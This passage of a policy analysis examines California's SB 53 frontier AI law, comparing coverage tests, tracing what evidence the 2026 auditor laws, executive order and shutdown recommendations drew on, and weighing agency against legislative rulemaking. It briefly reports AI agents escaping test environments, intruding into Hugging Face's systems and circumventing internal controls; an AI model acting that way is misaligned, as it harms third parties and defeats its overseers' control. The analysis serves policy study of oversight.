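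The current text may already exclude Airbnb. A frontier developer must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and Alibaba, not Airbnb, did the original training. But the definition of frontier model includes the original training run in the total, so the wording is not completely clear. The department could settle this by recommending a sentence about whose computation counts, which would be more useful than many possible changes to the threshold.

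Curl's other case is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can rival the teacher while using far less computation. Curl suggested that the department might need to count the computation used to train the teacher in the student's total.

A company that trains a teacher above the threshold remains a frontier developer, but it could release the student without the transparency report that a frontier model needs. Another company that distills someone else's model would not become a frontier developer by doing so. Counting the teacher's computation toward the student's total would close this gap but create a bigger problem by covering too many models. If the teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, every model trained to imitate it would exceed the threshold, including a tiny one made by a graduate student. Many of these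 developers also could not find out how much computation the teacher used.

The department can only recommend changes to the definition, although Curl assumed it could make them itself. Both ambiguities will therefore remain until the Legislature acts, the Attorney General issues an interpretation or a court decides a case.

### Five tests compared

The department could keep the present threshold, choose another compute figure, or look at capability, revenue or research spending. Compute and capability can identify a frontier model, while revenue and research spending can only identify a type of company. A law that used only revenue or research spending would still need a way to decide which of a company's models require a transparency report.

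Each test in the table is graded on how well it serves the purpose of the definition it would be used for, and on four of the five considerations. The fifth, stakeholder input, is left out because it is a step the department has to take rather than a feature of a test.

| Test | Fit with purpose | Match with federal or international thresholds | Known in advance | Simple | Outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
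| More than 10^26 training operations | Fair, but getting worse | Poor | Good for new models, fair for updates | Good, except for models built on others | Poor |
| Another compute figure | Fair at first | Fair at 10^25, otherwise poor | Good for new models, fair for updates | Good, except for models built on others | Poor |
| Measured capability | Good | Poor | Poor before training, fair before deployment | Poor | Good for public models, poor for internal ones |
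| Revenue | Fair | Poor | Good | Good | Good for listed companies, fair for others |
| Research spending | Good | Poor | Good | Fair | Fair for listed companies, poor for others |

Choosing a new compute threshold would fix whichever error the department considered worse at the time, but the new number would become outdated in the same way. The Legislature could instead define a frontier model relative to the largest known training run, for example as any model that used at least a tenth as much computation. This definition would follow the frontier automatically, but a developer would need to know its rivals' training computation to determine whether the law covered it. Coverage would therefore be hard to determine early and hard to verify.

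A test of a model's capabilities would measure most directly what lawmakers care about, and it would identify a highly capable model however its developer trained it. But nobody can run the test before the model exists. If a high score brought extra duties, a company would also have a reason to make its model perform badly or to stop looking for better ways to use it.

Outsiders can test a publicly available model, but not one that a company uses only internally, like the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. The department would also have to choose the tests and replace them when models became too capable for them. The results would not necessarily identify unsafe models, either. DeepSeek's models stood out for how easily people could misuse them, which is different from how capable they were.

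The $500 million revenue test is easy to apply, and outsiders can check it when a company publishes its accounts. Hashim and colleagues report that Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, which should make its revenue easier to verify. But revenue is a weak measure of a company's resources. A new developer could raise $5 billion from investors and train a frontier model before selling anything. SB 53 would treat it as a small company and exempt it from the heaviest duties.

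A test based on research spending would cover that developer. It would also be harder to avoid through distillation or more efficient training, because it counts the whole company's research spending. Michigan's House Bill 4668 takes this approach, according to the Reason Foundation. It would cover any entity that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.

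The $5 million part of Michigan's test is a low threshold. If a chip costs $2 an hour to use and performs as in the example above, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of California's threshold of 10^26. Reaching California's threshold would cost about $139 million. As chips improve, the same money buys more computation, so a dollar threshold would also need updating.

The hardest part would be deciding which spending counts as research. A company may use the same chips to train models and serve customers, so it could classify some of their cost either way. Bommasani and colleagues also advised against generic company-level thresholds, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on revenue or spending alone.

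A sensible compromise would keep a compute threshold for models and count a frontier developer as large if it had either high revenue or high research spending. This would cover new, well-funded companies that don't yet have high revenue, without making the law much more complicated. The department could add a capability test for models just below the compute threshold, but only if people agreed on the tests and someone paid to run them.

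The five considerations tend to favor smaller changes than this. Three of them support tests that are easy to predict, apply or verify, and none addresses how many dangerous models a test would miss. A department that followed them closely could reasonably keep both existing tests and recommend, at most, new numbers for them.

### Do SB 53's filings contain the right data?

To choose between these tests, the department needs to know which models and companies each would cover. *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026) lists no requirement that developers report their training computation, revenue or research spending.

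| Test | Data the department needs | Does SB 53 require anyone to disclose it? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | Total training computation for each model, including updates | No. A transparency report may imply that a model is above the threshold, but gives no figure |
| Another compute figure | The same, including for models below 10^26 | No |
| Measured capability | Results from the same tests on models above and below the present threshold | Partly. Large frontier developers summarize their risk assessments, but choose their own tests |
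| Revenue | Yearly revenue of each developer and its affiliates | No |
| Research spending | Yearly spending on AI research by each developer | No |

The worst gap is in information about models that the law does not cover. To estimate the effect of lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^25, the department would need a list of models between the old and new figures, but their developers may have no duties under SB 53. The EPA could compare the coverage of different cut-offs for greenhouse gas reporting, but California's filings don't allow the same comparison.

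The department will therefore have to rely on public estimates, academic research and whatever companies volunteered through its form. These may be enough for a good recommendation. But because the information wouldn't have come from the mandate, the recommendation would be evidence that a scheduled review is useful, not that SB 53's disclosures improve later rules.

The state could close some of these gaps with small changes. The Legislature could require each transparency report to give the model's training computation as a range, such as 1–3 × 10^26 operations, so that companies would not have to reveal the exact figure. It could also ask companies just below the threshold to make a short confidential filing once a year. The filing would take little work for a company that already tracks its computing bills, but each additional company would weaken the promise that SB 53 leaves smaller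 developers alone.

The disclosure statements that New York and Illinois will require from 2027 should show which companies consider themselves large frontier developers. California can compare those companies with the ones that publish frameworks under SB 53, which would make it easy to spot a company that registers in New York but publishes nothing in California.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the November recommendations would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. That figure would cover only part of a company's research, but it might reveal a company that is advancing quickly and that the current compute threshold could miss because it has not trained a very large model.

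## What the AI laws and proposals of late 2026 drew on

In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI systems, and in November his administration proposed rules that would bind AI developers. These measures are the first chance to see whether California's lawmakers used the information SB 53 required companies to disclose. According to the public record so far, they relied on company essays, accounts of hacking incidents, other governments' bills and expert advice, and there is no documented use of the SB 53 filings as evidence.

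### Two laws about auditors

SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a role for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess the safety of AI systems. The framework is voluntary, according to a California State Senate press release. The state's Government Operations Agency will set requirements for IVOs' expertise, methods and independence, and will convene working groups to identify safety standards. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, so any substantive rules in them apply to the auditors.

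Both bills predate the filings made under SB 53. Bauer-Kahan introduced hers in February 2025, and staff analyzed it that April in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025). SB 813 began that same spring as a bill that would have given immunity from civil suits over harm caused by an AI model that a private organization had certified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). By January 2026, the bill, sponsored by a group called Fathom, instead proposed a state commission on AI standards, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

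The fullest account of what legislators were told is the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which staff wrote for a hearing on 1 July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect and eight days before the intrusion into Hugging Face. To show that audits work, staff described a 1980s airline booking program that put American Airlines' flights first, a ProPublica investigation of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and a Twitter photo-cropping tool that favored white faces.

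For advanced AI, staff quoted Anthropic at length. In 2024 the company had written that nobody yet knew what standards a testing law should use, and that trying a prototype was the way to find out. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and that governments should be able to block models that fail independent tests. Staff also summarized Illinois's SB 315 and a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which licensed IVOs would check large developers twice a year.

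The committee's analysis of SB 813 discusses SB 53 as existing law, as a bill that lost its audit requirement, and as the model for Illinois, but it never uses SB 53 filings as evidence. Confidentiality cannot be the reason, because some of the most relevant filings are public. SB 53 requires large developers to publish, whenever they deploy a new frontier model, the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risk. Staff could have counted how many models had any outside evaluation, which is one of the first things a legislator would want to know about a bill on that subject. The committee had some reason to leave the filings out, since SB 813 covers AI in every industry and these reports describe only a few companies' largest models.

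The most useful information in the analysis came from opponents. Staff found a possible explanation for why so many bills with audit requirements had failed or lost those requirements in a letter opposing AB 1405, in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". Staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standard, which SB 813 and AB 1405 are meant to supply. Similarly, in 2008, a draft rule led mortgage lenders to give the Federal Reserve figures that mandatory reporting had not produced.

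In the same document, a request can be traced from a letter to a clause. Encode asked for the Legislature to appoint a share of the proposed commission. Staff quoted the request, and the amended text printed below it gives one appointment to the Speaker of the Assembly and one to the Senate Rules Committee. Nothing in the analysis can be traced to an SB 53 filing in this way.

The July intrusion came too late to inspire SB 813, but it may have won votes. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 31 to 7. On 30 August, LegiScan's *CA SB813* shows, the Assembly passed the bill by 67 to 6 and the Senate gave its final approval by 39 to 0. Between the two Senate votes, McNerney had also amended the bill to satisfy critics, so the intrusion can't fully explain why the no votes disappeared. McNerney himself gave a different reason for the bill, saying that California had to act because Washington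 was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026). His press release also traced the idea to the working group of 2025, whose report came out before SB 53 became law.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and supported it only after Newsom had signed it. On 21 August 2026, the company asked California to strengthen the law, becoming the first major AI developer to do so, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

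OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. That definition fits what OpenAI's own agents had done at Hugging Face, whose chief executive had called 18 days earlier for companies to be forced to disclose such attacks. It would not cover a model that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring but never touched another company's systems, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger security against models that circumvent internal controls.

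Companies that ask for regulation may expect it to hurt their competitors more. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals by raising those rivals' costs. A year earlier, when it was arguing against state rules, OpenAI had made much the same point in a letter to Newsom, warning that large firms can absorb compliance costs that new companies often cannot. The proposal could still be a good one, and Kimura thought the protections might be needed.

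Nathan Calvin of Encode found OpenAI's account of its own past support for SB 53 "a little funny" but welcomed the request. He wrote that policymakers still find it novel that a model can be dangerous before its release, and that hearing this from OpenAI helps.

If Calvin was right about policymakers, SB 53's filings had not served one of their main purposes. The internal-use risk summaries deal largely with danger before release, yet by late August they had evidently not changed how policymakers in general saw the problem. One public hacking incident and a LinkedIn post seem to have had more effect on policymakers' views.

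OpenAI's request came in the last days of the legislative session, too late for an ordinary bill.

### The September order and the November recommendations

Newsom's executive order of 18 September took up several of the same problems. Random Lengths News reports that the order told the Government Operations Agency to speed up both auditor laws and to convene experts, who had two months to advise on four possible changes to state law:

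- placing an IVO inside each frontier company's labs
- having the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments verified to a standard that an IVO considers adequate
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and checking regularly that it works
- extending the definition of a critical safety incident to loss-of-control events like the one at Hugging Face.

The filings appear in this list as documents that someone needs to check. That fits what the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said in August, that she could not tell whether any company was complying. The evidence for the order was the Hugging Face attack, which companies had disclosed voluntarily.

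The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom announced it two days later. The Government Operations Agency wrote it in consultation with Cal OES and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under President Biden; and the professors Gillian Hadfield and Rob Reich.

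They recommended that the state set baseline safety standards and that licensed IVOs test models throughout training, development and deployment. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, these organizations would give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Other recommendations would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and use a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, the public computing project that SB 53 created.

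The Governor of California's announcement justifies all this by citing "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in other organizations' systems. The best-known of these also came to light without a mandatory report. But the announcement is only a summary, and the report may rest on sources not mentioned there.

The November report recommends that the state consider assigning auditors to AI companies instead of letting the companies hire them. The recommendation closely matches outside testimony from October, when Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. CalMatters reports both without stating that the testimony led to the proposal, but evaluators' experience of this pressure would support it.

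| Measure | Evidence its authors or supporters used | Kind of evidence | Role of SB 53's filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Audits of older algorithms; Anthropic's proposals; a trade group letter; Illinois and federal bills | Press investigations, voluntary company statements, expert judgment | None in the July 2026 analysis |
| AB 1405 | The spread of AI audits without agreed standards for auditors | Mostly expert judgment | None existed when Bauer-Kahan introduced it |
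| September order | The Hugging Face intrusion | Voluntary disclosures, an outside investigation, press reports | Documents that need verification |
| November recommendations | "Dozens of recent incidents"; four outside experts; advice from Cal OES | Voluntary disclosures, press reports, expert judgment | Not documented, but possible through Cal OES |

The last cell stays open because Cal OES holds the incident reports and the internal-use risk summaries, and its staff could have passed on what they had learned without quoting a document. Outsiders currently cannot tell whether they did.

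### The 48-hour deadline

The November report recommends giving developers 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days. Whether information in SB 53's filings improved this recommendation depends on the four questions: was the information new, did the mandate produce it, can someone trace it to the recommendation, and would the recommendation have been worse without it?

No published figure from the filings bears on the recommended 48-hour deadline. The obvious source for a shorter deadline is the law in New York and Illinois, which had both already chosen 72 hours. Matching them would cut California's present 360-hour deadline by 288 hours, about 92% of the recommended 312-hour cut. Present evidence does not show that the recommendation drew on the filings.

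The intrusion doesn't support the shorter deadline very well either. The state decided the event was not reportable, so no deadline applied, and a shorter one would not have helped OpenAI discover the attack sooner. The wider definition of an incident matters far more than the shorter deadline.

If developers have filed any incident reports, Cal OES knows how soon after discovery they arrived and how much the companies understood by then. Reports that came quickly but explained little would be evidence for the two-stage reporting that Arnold and Llerena suggested.

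### The state's power to shut down a model

Of the three recommendations examined here, only the shutdown power is a substantive rule. Officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of the model. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court and seek a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. UA.News reports that Cal OES would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

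The November report would require developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. SB 1047, which predates SB 53, also had a shutdown requirement, but the report adds an official with the power to order a shutdown.

Lawmakers learned from the 2026 incidents that models do escape and attack strangers' computers. But that information was disclosed voluntarily, so it can't be credited to the mandate. The remedy also doesn't fit the incidents well. According to CalMatters, the power is for cases in which a company refuses to contain its system. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI refused, and a state order would have come after Hugging Face had already stopped the attack.

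An official can use a shutdown power only if the state learns of the danger in time. SB 53's ordinary incident reports and quarterly risk summaries could easily come too late, and its 24-hour notice covers only imminent danger of death or serious injury. California would therefore need faster and broader reporting, or on-site auditors, for the power to be of much use. This is a strong argument for adopting the recommendations together, and it is based on the reporting rules themselves, not on anything companies reported under them.

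Safety frameworks might have helped with the details, because they must describe how a company responds to serious incidents. Comparing the frameworks could show who at each company can halt a model and whether anyone has practiced doing it. No public evidence suggests that the experts made this comparison.

### Computing power used to automate AI development

The third recommendation would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This is another disclosure rule, so even a perfect score on the four questions would show only that one set of disclosures had improved the next.

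It is still the most plausible place to find the filings' influence. Cal OES staff who read a year of internal-use summaries would learn what the summaries leave out. Suppose several companies wrote that AI systems now do much of their research, but none gave a figure that officials could compare across companies. Staff might then recommend asking for one, and the filings would have improved the law by exposing a gap.

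But the experts could have reached the same idea without them. Amodei's June essay named automated research as one of four areas in which governments should require testing. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published three days after Newsom's order, listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. Anyone following the companies' public statements could see that officials lacked a measure of how far AI research had been automated. There is no record either way, so the answer on traceable use is "unknown".

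The figure will also need a careful definition. If an engineer asks a model to fix one line of code, the computation could count as automated development or as ordinary office work. If companies classified such requests differently, their figures would not be comparable, which is already a problem with their risk assessments.

### Newer bills

California may legislate before it has its first year of incident reports. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, reports that on 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted a bill and wanted the Legislature to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. If they keep to his schedule, they will vote on a shutdown power and outside oversight before 1 January, when the duty to send them the first digest of incident reports begins. The digest would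 then come a few weeks too late to inform the vote. Timing also decided whether the European Commission could use its evaluations.

The filings would have a better chance of influencing the law on a slower schedule. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). He wants to write "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", so he has already chosen the two main provisions, though the digests could still affect their details.

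The Great American AI Act was a federal discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Trahan has since released her own FRONTIER Act. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum. State Senator Wiener, who has just won a seat in Congress, has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there. Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in both chambers might support whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports to Congress and kill switches.

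The federal proposals share many ideas with California's, but those ideas drew little on the filings. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft in June 2026, before the intrusion and before any state had reported to its legislature on what AI developers had filed.

### A public shock, or a statute to build on?

One reading of these events is that a public shock drove the new proposals and SB 53 contributed nothing. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, supports this reading. It came out on the same day as Newsom's announcement and lists gaps in UK policy, including independent verification, controls on internal deployment, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a power to stop dangerous models. It too cites AI agents that had broken out of test environments. British legislators had no law like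 SB 53 and no filings, yet they produced much the same list as California's experts.

The comparison is imperfect because the British committee could read about SB 53 and California's debate, but it is about as close as anyone can get to seeing what California would have proposed without the filings.

The shock doesn't explain everything. McNerney and Bauer-Kahan had been working on their auditor bills for more than a year before it, and the working group had recommended outside evaluation in 2025. Expert opinion in 2026 partly continued that of 2025, with more alarming examples, because some of the same people gave the advice in both years. Hadfield, one of the four experts of 2026, had reviewed the working group's draft report, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead the working group, responded to the new recommendations as Anthropic's chief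 global affairs officer.

On the other reading, SB 53 mattered because California could build on it. Three of the nine further recommendations that CalMatters lists change or fund things SB 53 created: the incident deadline, the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. OpenAI framed its request as an amendment to SB 53. The September order asked for a better definition of "critical safety incident", a term legislators, companies and reporters were all using by then. Cal OES had an office that received reports and staff who could advise the experts. All of this probably made it easier to have a bill ready five days after the announcement.

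SB 53's failure also showed which definition to fix, after a Cal OES official testified that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the reporting threshold. Without the statute, legislators would have had to guess where to set the threshold, and they might well have made the same mistake in 2027. But this lesson came from applying the law to a public event, and it would have been just as clear if no company had ever filed anything.

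The second reading is a reasonable defense of SB 53, but not of the promise that disclosed information would lead to better rules. An agency, a vocabulary and a text to amend are useful, but almost any first law would produce them, and SB 1047 would have too. The committee analyses of Newsom's bill will be the next test of that promise. If one of them cites a number from the risk summaries to support a clause, that will be the first traceable use of the filings.

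## Who can act on the evidence, and what waiting costs

California's agencies can recommend changes to SB 53 but can make very few themselves. New York's new AI office will be able to write regulations, and the European Commission can change its compute threshold without a new law. These differences affect how long it takes to turn a lesson from the filings into a rule, and so how much harm can happen in the meantime.

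### Who can change a rule without a new law

SB 53 gives Cal OES one power to write regulations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the office can designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents as equivalent to California's own if they are at least as strict and are meant to address catastrophic risk. This power doesn't let Cal OES write better rules of its own.

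New York went further by giving its Department of Financial Services what Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority". When Governor Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the final version lets the department supply some of the missing detail. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the department may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". Large frontier developers will pay for the department's new office through a special charge, so it should depend less on the state budget than Cal OES does.

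New York's regulations still have to carry out the act, which mainly requires disclosure. The office could probably make companies report more about the tests they run, but it would have a harder time defending a regulation that required a particular test.

According to BillTrack50, Illinois's emergency management agency will run the reporting system and issue guidance. Guidance can clarify what counts as a critical safety incident, but a company doesn't usually break the law just by ignoring it. BillTrack50's description leaves unclear whether the agency can also write binding regulations.

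The European Union's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold of 10^25 operations when technological change makes it necessary. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a binding measure it writes under a power given to it by lawmakers. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object and can extend that by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the size of its training dataset or its number of business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the threshold misses.

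Developers of models above the EU threshold have to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The Commission can therefore extend substantive rules to more companies by lowering the threshold. None of the US state agencies appears able to do that under the three disclosure laws.

| Body | What it can change by itself | What still needs legislators |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Technology | Nothing | Every change it recommends |
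| Cal OES | Which federal rules count as equivalent | Nearly everything else |
| New York's AI office | Regulations that carry out the act, including extra reporting | Probably any required level of safety |
| Illinois emergency management agency | Guidance | Any change to the act |
| European Commission | The compute threshold, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The duties of developers above the threshold |

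As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires a yearly review of the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and a full evaluation by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission can also change the compute threshold, but the Act sets no yearly deadline for reconsidering it. California has a regular date for reconsidering its threshold, but no agency there has the power to change it.

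### How the Attorney General lost the power to update SB 53

The version of SB 53 in the California State Assembly's July 2025 analysis would have let the Attorney General adopt regulations redefining "large developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. If the Attorney General did nothing, the threshold of 10^26 operations would have stayed in force.

The Attorney General could have used this power to cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier. If smaller or less advanced developers seemed to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to send the Legislature a proposal promptly, but could not have regulated them without a new law. The privacy committee's summary of the September version mentions no such duty for anyone.

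Encode (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, defended the power by pointing out that the working group had advised policymakers to make sure thresholds could adapt over time. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups also wanted the law to adapt, but objected to giving the Attorney General "unfettered or unchecked authority" over whom it covered. They argued that agencies without AI expertise should not redefine a law's scope without adequate public input or legislative oversight. They also pointed out that the bill allowed yearly updates but did not require the Attorney General to examine the evidence every year.

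The trade groups had a point about expertise, because the Attorney General's office is mainly a legal office. It would also have enforced SB 53, so the same officials would have decided which companies they could take to court. But the groups warned that a compute threshold would soon become obsolete and force the state to change the law again. Removing the office's power to make updates made that problem worse, because every update now needs a bill.

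By September, the bill instead told the Department of Technology to make recommendations. The Assembly committee listed this among 13 changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". At the hearing on 11 September 2025, Adam Billen of Encode testified that the final amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties, according to CalMatters' transcript. Neither the committee nor Billen said who had asked for this change. The trade groups' objection is the most likely explanation, though the Business Software Alliance (2025) only mentioned the power in its August letter opposing the bill and focused on other complaints.

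The change made every update take about a year longer. The Attorney General could have had a new definition in force by January 2027, when the department's first recommendations are due. A law based on those recommendations would normally take effect in January 2028.

However, the Attorney General's power would not have solved the biggest problem of SB 53's first year, because it covered the definition of "large developer", not that of "critical safety incident". A power over the incident definition was less necessary in the July draft, which defined incidents much more broadly. They included any loss of control that damaged property, and unauthorized access to a model's weights even if nobody got hurt. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably have been reportable under that draft.

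The committee's proposed amendments that month would also have required developers to report when a model first reached one of their own danger thresholds. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to tell the state in February 2026 that it had rated a model a "high" cybersecurity risk for the first time. The Legislature narrowed what companies had to report and gave up the quickest way to update the law in the same round of negotiations.

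### Speed and expertise against control and predictability

The record doesn't clearly show that agencies act faster than legislatures, although speed is one of the usual arguments for agency rulemaking, along with greater knowledge. In California, a law took effect less than seven months after the working group's final report in 2025. The Federal Reserve took about 21 months from proposing its mortgage rule to putting most of it into effect, and the EPA took 22 months to finish the greenhouse gas reporting rule after Congress ordered it.

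An agency's main advantage is that it can act when nobody else is paying attention. California's Legislature moved quickly on AI because the governor and a determined senator wanted a law. A technical fix to an incident form may never attract that kind of support, but an agency with staff assigned to the subject can still make it.

Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have limited power over incident reports. That power would also cover reporting on unreleased models, and agencies could use it to drop questions as well as add them, since an event that surprises everyone in 2026 may be so well understood by 2028 that another report of it adds little. Arnold and Llerena would also let agencies investigate, because officials often don't know what to ask until something has happened. They point out that if reports go to an agency with little authority, society bears the burden of reporting without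 most of the benefit.

There are good reasons to keep bigger decisions with legislators. Voters can remove legislators, who also have to defend their choices in public. Companies also need to know the rules before they start a training run that may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A definition that officials can change every year makes that planning harder, even if each change is sensible.

An agency can also use a flexible power to weaken a rule, as the EPA has tried to do with greenhouse gas reporting. Supporters of agency power have reason to consider how an administration they dislike might use it.

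I would let agencies change which facts companies report, and leave the Legislature to decide what safety level companies must meet. A mistaken question on a form is easier to correct than a mistaken ban, which can end a product line. New York's law seems close to this division. Thresholds could be handled like the Commission's delegated acts, where the agency makes the change but elected politicians have a fixed time to stop it.

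### How federal law could end or redirect the process

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws by banning state rules on a subject or by passing a law that makes it impossible to obey both federal and state law. If Congress banned state reporting requirements for frontier models, Cal OES might have to stop collecting reports before anyone had used them to improve a rule. SB 53 similarly bars California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves.

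Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by late November 2026. In December 2025, President Trump tried to take control of AI regulation from the states through an executive order, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). Trump's order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, and all three frontier AI laws still stand.

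Federal action could also redirect California's process without ending it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes another Trump order that created a voluntary scheme for frontier models. The order set no compute threshold and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models to cover. If the director publishes a definition, California's Department of Technology will have to consider whether SB 53 requires the department to follow it. The federal definition would select models for a voluntary national security program, while California's determines who must obey a state law.

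If Cal OES designated a federal reporting rule as equivalent to California's, developers might file with a federal agency instead, and California's yearly digest could become almost empty. New York's office will also be able to approve federal alternatives for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

That could improve national policy. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead whenever AI raises serious national security concerns, because states often lack the money, expertise and political standing. They find it confusing that some state laws restrict sharing what companies report about internal use, the information most likely to matter for national security. A federal agency could act on a pattern that California can only describe. The danger is that Congress stops the states from collecting evidence long before a federal agency starts.

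Both sides of the SB 53 debate wanted a national law. The Business Software Alliance called a single national law the most effective approach, and Senator Wiener told the September hearing that one federal regulation would be ideal. But he did not want California to wait for Congress, which he noted had never passed even a basic data privacy law.

### Two years from incident to law

Suppose a model escaped from a test environment in January 2026, and its developer reported this to Cal OES. The Legislature would normally learn of it from the first yearly digest, in January 2027. Legislators could introduce a bill that winter, pass it by September and send it to the governor. Most new California laws take effect on the following 1 January, so the law would apply from January 2028, two years after the escape.

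The wait would be shorter for an incident later in 2026, unless it was reported too late for the next digest. A developer that discovered an incident on 20 December would have until 4 January to report it. If Cal OES had already sent its digest by the time the report arrived, the incident would first appear in the January 2028 digest, and a law responding to it would take effect in January 2029.

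New York could be quicker. If its office learned of an incident in January 2027, spent three months drafting a regulation, two months taking comments and three months finishing the text, the regulation could take effect that September. These durations are illustrative, and the federal examples suggest they are optimistic. Illinois could be slower, because its agency doesn't have to report to lawmakers until January 2029.

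California can move faster. A bill can take effect immediately if the Legislature declares it urgent and passes it with two-thirds of the votes in each house. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Governor Newsom asked for a new law within weeks of receiving his experts' advice. But that intrusion was public, and the two-year timetable matters most for incidents that only the filings reveal, which are also the incidents that would best justify a reporting law.

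### How far AI moves in two years

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes "faster than prescriptive rules can track". But rapid change also makes reported evidence outdated, so a rule that takes effect in January 2028 could be based on what a model did in January 2026.

METR tries to measure the pace of AI progress by timing how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019–2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months for the length of cyber tasks that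 models complete 80% of the time.

Small differences in the doubling time become enormous over two years:

- At seven months, the length of task grows about 11-fold.
- At four months, it grows 64-fold.
- At 89 days, it grows almost 300-fold.

The last of these is a poor basis for planning a law. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. METR also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that limit. And a model that can finish a two-week programming task isn't necessarily more dangerous in proportion to the task's length.

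Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, is a steadier measure. Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, legislators relying on two-year-old evidence would be regulating models whose best score was about 28 points higher than when the evidence was collected. That is slightly more than the gap of about 24 points between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5, released in August 2025.

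The number of models that a fixed threshold covers also changes quickly. Crowell & Moring cite a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, nearly doubling each year. At that rate, a threshold that covered 30 models when it was recommended in January 2027 could cover about 56 when it became law a year later.

### When is waiting worth it?

Suppose legislators have to choose between two rules that are equally likely to be right. The wrong one causes a loss of 10 units over the time it stays in force, and the right one causes none. If they choose today, the expected loss is 0.5 × 10 = 5 units.

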